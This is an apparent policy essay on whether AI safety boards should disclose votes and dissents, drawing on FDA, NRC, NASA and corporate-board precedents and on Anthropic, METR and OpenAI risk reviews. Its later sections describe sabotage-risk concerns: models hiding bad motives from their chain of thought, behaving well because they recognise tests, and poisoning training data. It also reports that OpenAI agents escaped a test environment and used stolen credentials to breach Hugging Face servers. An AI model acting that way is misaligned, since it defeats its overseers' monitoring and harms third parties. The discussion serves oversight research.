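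When a board succeeds in hiding a split, people trust a close decision as much as a clear one, and this formula leaves out that harm. An experiment on justified trust would have to measure it too. Participants could read about a series of decisions by a fictional AI developer's board and estimate the chance that each model is safe. The experimenters would know the right answers and pay participants for accuracy. Some participants would see only the decision, some would also see the vote count, and some would see the count with short reasons from each side. Another group would see only the decision at first and later read in a newspaper that the board had concealed a split.

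The experimenters could then compare each group's trust in the board with the accuracy of the group's estimates. If seeing the vote count lowered trust and improved accuracy, disclosure would be working as intended. If it lowered trust equally after 4 to 3 and 6 to 1 votes, readers would need more help to interpret it. The experimenters should also ask participants beforehand whether they want AI companies to move faster or slower, since the court studies suggest that people judge a decision mainly by whether they like it.

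The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share of people who trust the board. With four groups, that is around 6,400 people, more than ten times as many as Salamone had.

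## Safety regulators, expert panels and company boards

Drug regulators, nuclear regulators and space agencies have to decide whether something dangerous is safe enough to use, often on incomplete evidence. That is closer to a safety board's work than setting interest rates or hearing appeals. Company directors are a useful comparison because management often influences whether they keep their seats, and shareholders can sue them if a decision goes badly wrong.

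### Public votes on new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it. In difficult cases, it may first consult an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists, with a few patient and consumer representatives. At a typical one-day meeting, the company and FDA staff present the evidence. Members then question them, discuss the evidence and vote, for example on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The public can watch, and members' names and votes go on the record. The FDA then makes its own decision.

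In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA rejected secret ballots because it thought people should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who held it. Naming voters also lets researchers look for bias. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* compares members' votes with their financial ties to drug companies. Members who had a conflict by the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those who had one by a broader definition were less likely to. Votes were more strongly related to members' expertise and other characteristics than to their financial ties.

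The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and reports that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. The FDA approved 85% of new drugs within a year of a vote in favour, and 12% within a year of a vote against. The votes did not necessarily cause these decisions, since the FDA may already have been leaning the same way.

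The public can see when the FDA overrules a committee. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after the committee had voted almost unanimously against it. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, one of Daval's co-authors, and congressional committees investigated. If OpenAI's leadership overruled the SAG, outsiders might never find out.

The FDA can avoid a public disagreement with an advisory committee by not asking for its advice. Daval and colleagues found that the number of advisory committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. They do not know why, but the work of preparing for a meeting may be part of the reason. A developer that had to publish its safety board's votes could also avoid disagreement by not asking the board to vote, so a disclosure rule would have to specify which decisions need a vote.

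Two FDA committee votes in 2026 show what a vote count adds to a recommendation. In June, one committee unanimously supported a new flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to let specialised pharmacies make two peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers have promoted (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). Nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for their claimed uses (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Both committees voted in favour, but a doctor would have good reason to treat the two recommendations differently.

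### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, FDA committee members usually voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chair called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The drug's manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

On 1 August 2007 the FDA's committees switched to simultaneous voting, mostly with electronic buttons. Members now announce and explain their votes after voting closes. The agency made the change because it worried that early votes could influence later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience.

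*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses the switch from voting in turn to voting simultaneously to measure herding, which happens when members follow earlier votes against their own judgment. The paper covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and 29% when they voted simultaneously.

That gap alone doesn't prove herding, since the later drugs might have been more contentious. Newham and Midjord therefore fitted a model in which each member forms a private opinion of the drug, and some members also consider the votes cast before theirs. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't copy each other. The order of the sequential votes shows how much extra agreement followed a run of yeses or noes.

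They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes changed as a result. Even this limited herding made unanimity far less meaningful. In their simulations of drugs that seemed equally likely to be good or bad, it raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%), so an expert who joins a safety board for a single decision may be especially likely to follow earlier votes.

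*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* fits the herding account less well. It covers divided votes on a medical devices panel from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple herding should have produced the opposite pattern in the sequential votes, so seating and speaking order may matter in ways the herding model leaves out.

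Simultaneous voting may also improve the discussion. Members who cannot see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to ask what those colleagues think. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyses transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the switch to simultaneous voting, members covered a wider range of topics, shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

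The same study follows drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety label.

| After approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| The FDA added a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| The FDA strengthened an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

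These results are encouraging because committees had not simply become stricter, as they recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it. But the newer drugs had spent less time on the market, and once the analysis adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant.

Other changes could also explain that fall. All the committees switched on the same day, which left no comparison group, and Congress gave the FDA new safety powers a few weeks later. The share of drugs that carried a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% to 53%, based on the figures in the table. Committees may have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA may have become more cautious after Vioxx.

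The FDA published members' names and votes both before and after 2007, so this evidence doesn't show the effect of publication. A safety board could adopt simultaneous voting without publishing anything. Members should still discuss the question before voting, since *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) finds that deliberation makes FDA committees considerably more accurate.

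### Recorded disagreement at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear reactors. Its five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, vote in writing on papers from the staff. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records*, an online archive that goes back to 1997, gives each commissioner's vote and views.

Commissioners at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve one part of a proposal and reject another. The *Commission Voting Record* (2026) on changes to reactor oversight shows that three of the five did both, so a count of yes and no votes would have left out most of what the commissioners thought. They voted on different dates between September and December 2025, and the NRC released the record in January 2026.

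A dissent can also state what would change the dissenter's vote. In February 2012, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster, the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted no because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would adopt the safety lessons of Fukushima before it started up. A safety board member who objects to a release because one safeguard is missing could likewise name that safeguard.

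The commissioners' votes do not reveal what the NRC's engineers think. For that, the agency has a formal procedure called a *differing professional opinion*, which an employee can file against an established agency position. (A separate process covers drafts.) The NRC (2023) sets out the steps in a directive:

- The employee talks to a supervisor and, if that fails, files a written opinion. The agency gives paid time to write it, and a manager can submit it for an employee who wants confidentiality.
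- A panel of knowledgeable staff reviews the opinion. The employee chooses one of its members, according to NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*.
- A senior manager reads the panel's report and gives a written decision with reasons. The goal is to finish within 135 business days, or about six months.
- The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

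When staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of such an opinion, they must attach the case file, so the opinion reaches the people who decide even if the public never sees it.

After a case closes, the NRC asks the employee whether management should consider releasing the file, and the employee can ask the agency to remove their name. Management decides whether to release it, whatever the employee prefers, and the manager who ruled on the opinion has the final say over which parts to release. An AI developer that copied the procedure should probably give that power to someone else, since a manager who rejected a warning has a reason to keep it private.

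Six months is also too long for most model releases, although the directive has a faster route for some cases and tells managers to act on opinions that raise an immediate safety problem. The procedure also hasn't removed the fear of speaking up. The NRC revised it partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals against staff who raised concerns. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture for former commissioners, managers and staff, and part of one of the four sessions was about improving the procedure.

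### Warnings that never reached the top

NASA's two space shuttle disasters show what can happen without such a route. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol asked for a break, and four of its senior managers then decided among themselves to recommend a launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

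The presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' original advice or their continuing opposition. It concluded that the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

Publishing the vote would not have helped, because the four managers were unanimous and the engineers had no vote. The engineers' warning only had to reach people a few levels up NASA's hierarchy that night, not the public. A rule that every recommendation must include the objections to it might have been enough.

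Publishing dissents might have helped in 1985, when engineers at Thiokol were already writing alarmed memos about damaged seals. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers' argument looked weaker than it was because they focused on flights with damaged seals. The commission found that the link with cold weather was much clearer when flights without damage were included. Outside experts might have noticed this if they had seen the data in 1985, though NASA might have ignored them too.

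The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, insisted on adding a separate opinion to its report about how NASA judged risk. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Outsiders would have learned far more from a published range of estimates than from an announcement that the shuttle was ready to fly.

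In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the request. An engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an angry email about this but never sent it to the managers. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Investigators found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, while denying them the pictures they needed to do so.

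Publishing votes would have revealed nothing in this case either, because nobody voted on the pictures. Safety boards should therefore record every request for more testing that management rejects, as well as votes on the final decision.

NASA handled a later disagreement much more openly. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next flight of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the agency disclosed the dispute before the launch. Scolese and O'Connor, who were mainly worried about losing the shuttle, said they would not appeal because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the vehicle.

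*Discovery* returned safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right. The public learned before the flight who had objected, why, and which risk the objectors were willing to accept. The case is probably the closest precedent for a safety board that wants to publish a dissent on a release.

### Minority views without names

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts. Panels of five members prepare the board's rulings, and a majority of the whole board approves them. When members disagree, the published ruling usually describes what "a minority" thought, without giving names or a count.

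In May 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but told the company to replace the open-ended ban with a defined penalty. A minority thought that Trump's posts had also broken the rule against inciting violence, and wanted Facebook to require suspended users to admit wrongdoing before they could return. The published decision gave both arguments without naming the members who had made them.

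Anonymity helps members who might face threats or pressure from their own governments, but it stops readers from checking whether a member always sides with the company. Meta's Oversight Board had about 20 members when it decided the Trump case, so a minority view was much harder to trace to a member than it would be on a small safety board.

The Oversight Board's work is also less secret than a safety board's. Its members mostly argue about posts and published rules, so they can explain a disagreement without telling anyone how to misuse a product.

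### Directors' votes in China

Companies in most countries keep directors' votes private. Since late 2004, however, China has required its listed companies to disclose when an independent director (one with no other significant tie to the company) declines to support a proposal, and to give the director's reasons.

Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao used these records in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), which covers votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, so the quality of the proposal could not explain why their votes differed. Comparing directors across companies would not rule out that explanation, because troubled companies may attract both bad proposals and critical directors.

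Directors with more at stake in their careers, such as younger ones and those with more valuable reputations, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later received more seats on other boards, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Companies also improved, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to what they learned from the dissent.

At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, newcomers seem to have become more guarded when they learned that the public would read their words. The difference may come from who controls a person's next job. An independent director who objects to a dubious deal can earn a reputation with other companies and avoid punishment. An employee on a safety board depends much more on the current employer, so the Chinese result probably applies better to outside trustees than to employees.

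Dissent can still hurt a director's career. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, who also studied Chinese companies, found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether. Directors in their study dissented more often after the chair who had appointed them left, or shortly before leaving the board themselves. Loyalty to the chair apparently kept some of them from dissenting earlier.

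Neither study can show how the same directors would have voted in private. Some may have settled their objections before the meeting or resigned instead of dissenting, and neither would appear in the disclosed votes.

### What US law already reveals

US law makes a listed company disclose a disagreement mainly when a director leaves over it. If an executive knows that a director resigned or refused to stand for re-election over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days. It must also file any letter the director wrote about the disagreement and give the director a chance to correct its account.

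Companies do not always disclose why a director resigned, even when they are required to. In 2006 Thomas Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard in protest at how the company had investigated leaks to the press. Hewlett-Packard announced his resignation without giving the reason, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, later found that the company had broken its disclosure rules.

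No such duty arises when a director dissents but stays. The rule also doesn't cover employees who resign from an advisory group such as the SAG, unless they are directors too. It may encourage resignation, because a director who wants the public to know about a dispute can force disclosure by leaving, but then loses any further influence.

Directors who stay can protect themselves by putting their dissent in the minutes. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, a director who attended a meeting is presumed to have agreed with its decisions unless the minutes record the director's dissent or abstention, or the director promptly gives written notice of it. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated, has a narrower provision for directors who object to unlawful dividends and share purchases. In both cases the dissent is kept in the company's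 records and isn't made public.

In Delaware, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, can demand board minutes and the materials directors received. Amendments in 2025 narrowed this right and let companies require confidentiality. Shareholders might be able to obtain a record of the SAG's split vote if it appeared in a paper for the company's directors, but it would be much harder to obtain if it had stayed within the SAG.

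### Lawsuits over published and hidden doubts

A serious objection from company lawyers is that published dissents could be used against the company in court. Suppose a safety board votes 5 to 2 to release a model, and the two dissenters write that its filter will not stop a determined attacker. If an attacker then gets past the filter and hurts people, the victims' lawyers could quote the dissent as proof that the company knew of the danger. Under federal rules of evidence, a court can generally admit an employee's statement about their own work against the employer, even if the company's leaders disagreed with it.

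Shareholders could cite a published dissent in a fraud suit if the share price fell. In US securities fraud cases, investors usually have to set out specific facts before they can demand internal documents, and the dissent might supply those facts. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise board members to write as little as possible, which would weaken both the discussion and the record.

A dissent kept private can still come out in a lawsuit, because once the case gets far enough, the other side can usually demand emails, drafts and minutes. Legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, but it does not cover an engineer's doubts just because a lawyer received a copy. Jurors may also judge a company more harshly if it hid what it knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, the plaintiffs used internal documents to show that Ford knew how to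 make the fuel tank safer and how little it would cost. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Directors can also be liable for failing to look for danger. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. A similar claim against Boeing's directors, filed after two crashes of the 737 Max, settled for $237.5 million. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must show bad faith and not just poor judgment. A board that recorded a dissent, answered it and ordered more tests would be in a stronger position than one with empty minutes, though recording the dissent and doing nothing might leave it in a weaker one.

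In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main rule against securities fraud by saying nothing, but can by telling investors a half-truth. An earlier case, *Omnicare* (2015), considered a situation similar to a split vote. The court imagined a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful. The company would not mislead them by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. It could mislead them if it had made the statement against its lawyers' advice.

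By that reasoning, a developer that sells shares to the public could probably describe a model as safe without mentioning that one member of its safety board had doubts. It would take a much bigger risk if it said the same after overruling a board that had unanimously opposed the release. The risk after a 4 to 3 vote falls somewhere between, and would depend heavily on how the company worded its announcement. "The board approved the release by 4 votes to 3" is harder to attack as misleading than "our safety experts concluded that the model is safe".

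## What AI developers have disclosed about internal disagreement

AI developers have disclosed some disagreement despite the legal risk. The fullest early disclosure came on 28 October 2025, when Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). *Sabotage risk* is the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, then a few months old, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two critical reviews alongside the report, one by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR.

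Both groups of reviewers saw evidence that the public could not. Both accepted the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument for it, much as a judge does in a concurring opinion. The internal review named its authors, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, so readers knew which employees had criticised their colleagues' work. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern in the reviews. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements but published without waiting for consensus.

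Being open carried little risk for Anthropic because this was a practice run. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold that would have required such an assessment, so no release depended on it (Anthropic, 2025). The reviewers also had no vote. The pilot shows that a developer can publish signed criticism from its own staff, but not that it would do so if the criticism threatened a launch.

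The report gives no precise probability of sabotage because its authors did not think they understood the threats well enough to agree on one. Publishing each author's rough estimate would have shown readers how much the estimates differed.

### What the reviewers disputed

Much of Anthropic's argument relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company argued that Opus 4 could not carry out a complicated plan without giving itself away in that text or leaving other traces. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly accepted this, but raised three objections that it classed as significant:

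- A model might not need to write anything down to conceal a bad motive. Training could have taught it to leave such motives out of its chain of thought.
- Opus 4 might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests without mentioning it, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models.

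METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no such harm.

The review also uncovered a factual mistake. METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in ways that affected its chain of thought. This matters because a model penalised for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without stopping the behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report, where it blamed "internal miscommunications" that came to light only through METR's questions. It also credited METR with speeding up changes in how it trains newer models.

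Nobody at Anthropic seems to have dissented on this point. As in the hidden-profile experiments, different people probably knew different facts, and someone had to ask the right question to bring those facts together. A vote would not have helped if every voter believed the same wrong answer. A confidential review might also have found the mistake, since METR asked its questions in private. But Anthropic may have investigated more thoroughly because it knew METR would publish an account of the process.

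METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Many of the disagreements had disappeared by publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. The process may have worked, since Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. But if METR had not also given the earlier numbers, readers would have underestimated how much the reviewers had first objected to.

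### METR's later reviews

METR went on to review at least three more of Anthropic's risk assessments:

| Anthropic's assessment | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Agreed that the risk was low | The model might hide bad motives without writing about them |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests |
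| Risk report of February 2026, section on automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| Risk report of August 2026, same section | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might already have crossed the policy's threshold |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion every time, so these reviews cannot show how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who thought a model was too dangerous to release.

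METR's agreement also depended partly on hindsight. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was more critical of the section on automated research, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on the evidence in the risk report alone (METR, 2026). A safety board deciding on a release cannot know how the model will behave in public use, so METR's later agreement is weak evidence that the original decision was well founded.

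METR published two versions of each review, one assessing Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one taking account of revisions. Readers could therefore see which criticisms the company had answered. A safety board could similarly publish a member's original objection together with the change that satisfied it. Readers would then see objections that improved a decision as well as those that didn't.

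Internal critics became less visible to the public after the pilot. Anthropic showed METR a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, according to METR (2026). For the February risk report, Anthropic included the internal review in a nonpublic document it gave METR. The public could read METR's assessment of the evidence but had no comparable access to the views of Anthropic's own critics.

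### A staff survey on automated research

For its February risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the company could no longer settle the question with them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

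The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to the risk report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say.

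Anthropic had mentioned the initial split in the Opus 4.6 *system card*, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards. But someone who read only the risk report would have thought that the staff had agreed from the start.

METR criticised the follow-up because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of worried answers but not increase it. People might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

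The wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff read that the survey was one of the main inputs to "ruling out or in" the higher risk level. The key question was in a table of abilities the company did not expect to see within three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

The lowest answer option was also far too broad. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result despite a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample and more information about how long participants had used the model. Its own experiments had led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

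A safety board that polls its members could make the same mistakes. It could avoid the worst of them by asking for percentages, questioning people on both sides, and publishing the first answers as well as the final ones. Anthropic has continued to survey its staff and included internal survey results in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic disclosed a great deal in its next risk report, and Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself. Anthropic's argument implied that the risk from misaligned models was "very low", but the company rated it "low" because it was less certain than before. It also admitted to several mistakes, one of which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.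 Anthropic later checked those chats and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A developer can disclose its mistakes without disclosing disagreements among its staff. METR indicated that most of the relevant researchers leaned towards "not crossed". This is perhaps the closest outsiders have come to seeing a vote count on one of Anthropic's threshold determinations, but it does not reveal how many leaned the other way or why.

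The report also contained a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude questioned whether Anthropic could rely on its alignment tests when the company knew in advance what it would measure. Claude has no career to protect, but Anthropic trains it, so readers should not treat its criticism as independent.

The LTBT could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. Mowshowitz urged the trustees to request one next time. They could do so without suspecting management of anything, and regular requests would be less confrontational than a single request during a dispute.

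### Publicity for outside critics but not for insiders

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, internal criticism of a risk report goes to executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their criticism. The reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review.

This arrangement protects employees from some of the pressure of publicity and lets them raise objections that directors and trustees have a chance to act on. But it also means the public hears least from the people who know the models best. An outside reviewer may learn about a disagreement only if the company chooses to disclose it or an employee mentions it.

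Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only if the LTBT asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The November 2026 ruling that Anthropic had met the threshold may make such reviews compulsory for heavily redacted reports, but this is uncertain because the company put its newest released model below the threshold.

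Timing limits the effect of an outside objection. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have approved the report. Anthropic hopes to move towards completing the external review before the board and trustees consider the report.

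Outside reviewers also depend on developers for access, and developers have had considerable power over what reviewers publish. According to METR, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February risk report. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, so they would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants developers to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them.

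OpenAI had similar control over METR's June 2026 evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company approved which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose. Perhaps no one softened a criticism under these arrangements, but readers have to take METR's word for that.

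### The unexplained dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

In OpenAI's best-known internal dispute, four of the company's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Their statement said he was not "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Employees, investors and reporters had to guess whether the dispute concerned safety, money or personal conduct.

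More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the removal, publicly said he regretted taking part. Altman returned within five days, and most of the four left the board. They had explained so little that potential supporters had little to defend, though a fuller explanation might not have kept them on the board, since employees had strong financial reasons to want the company to stay intact.

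The reasons for Altman's dismissal from OpenAI emerged slowly and from people with different interests. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's investigation, but not the full report. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025, a long memo in which Sutskever had criticised Altman's honesty became public through a lawsuit.

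Part of the dispute concerned an earlier safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new releases. According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, but Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The directors could discover this without a public record, but they needed reliable access to the safety board's decisions that did not depend on the chief executive.

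Several later critics of OpenAI spoke publicly only when they left the company. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. The same month, reporters revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic's current scaling policy rules out agreements that stop present or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

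### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and embedded assessors

In 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Readers cannot tell from the rating how divided the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was, or whether any members agreed with the rating but doubted that the safeguards were strong enough for release.

On 12 September 2026, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The embedded assessments of November 2026 give the company redaction rights and allow assessors to take concerns to the SSC. An embedded assessor could therefore tell directors about a disagreement even if the public does not hear about it. How much the public learns will depend on whether the company can redact criticism as well as secrets, and on whether assessors can disclose that a redaction exists.

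### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's commitment to outside scrutiny soon became part of a dispute with its staff. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts.

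Part of the dispute went back to July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. Korbak later said OpenAI had cited his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

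The other two researchers, Balesni and Wang, described different circumstances. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. They wrote that the company did not, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

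OpenAI denied that it had fired the researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called their conduct a breach of trust. Chan reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings. The researchers could have broken a reasonable rule, OpenAI could have selectively enforced an unclear rule against employees it found difficult, or both could be partly true. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could ask someone independent, such as an outside investigator reporting to the SSC, to examine them.

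Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage dissent. Employees who cannot tell permitted discussion from a breach of confidentiality have a reason to say less to everyone. The researchers wrote that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A disclosure rule for a safety board would need to be equally clear, so that members would know whether they could be dismissed for writing a separate opinion.

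The letter is a request that three oversight bodies protect the conditions that allow staff to disagree. It is not a dissent in the sense used for safety boards, because its authors were not objecting to a recorded decision of a board they belonged to. It does not reveal whether members of the three bodies shared the concern.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose risks and procedures, but do not explicitly require them to publish votes or dissents.

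California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any outside evaluators' role. They must send state officials summaries of risks from models they use internally. A developer could meet these requirements without mentioning that its safety board was divided.

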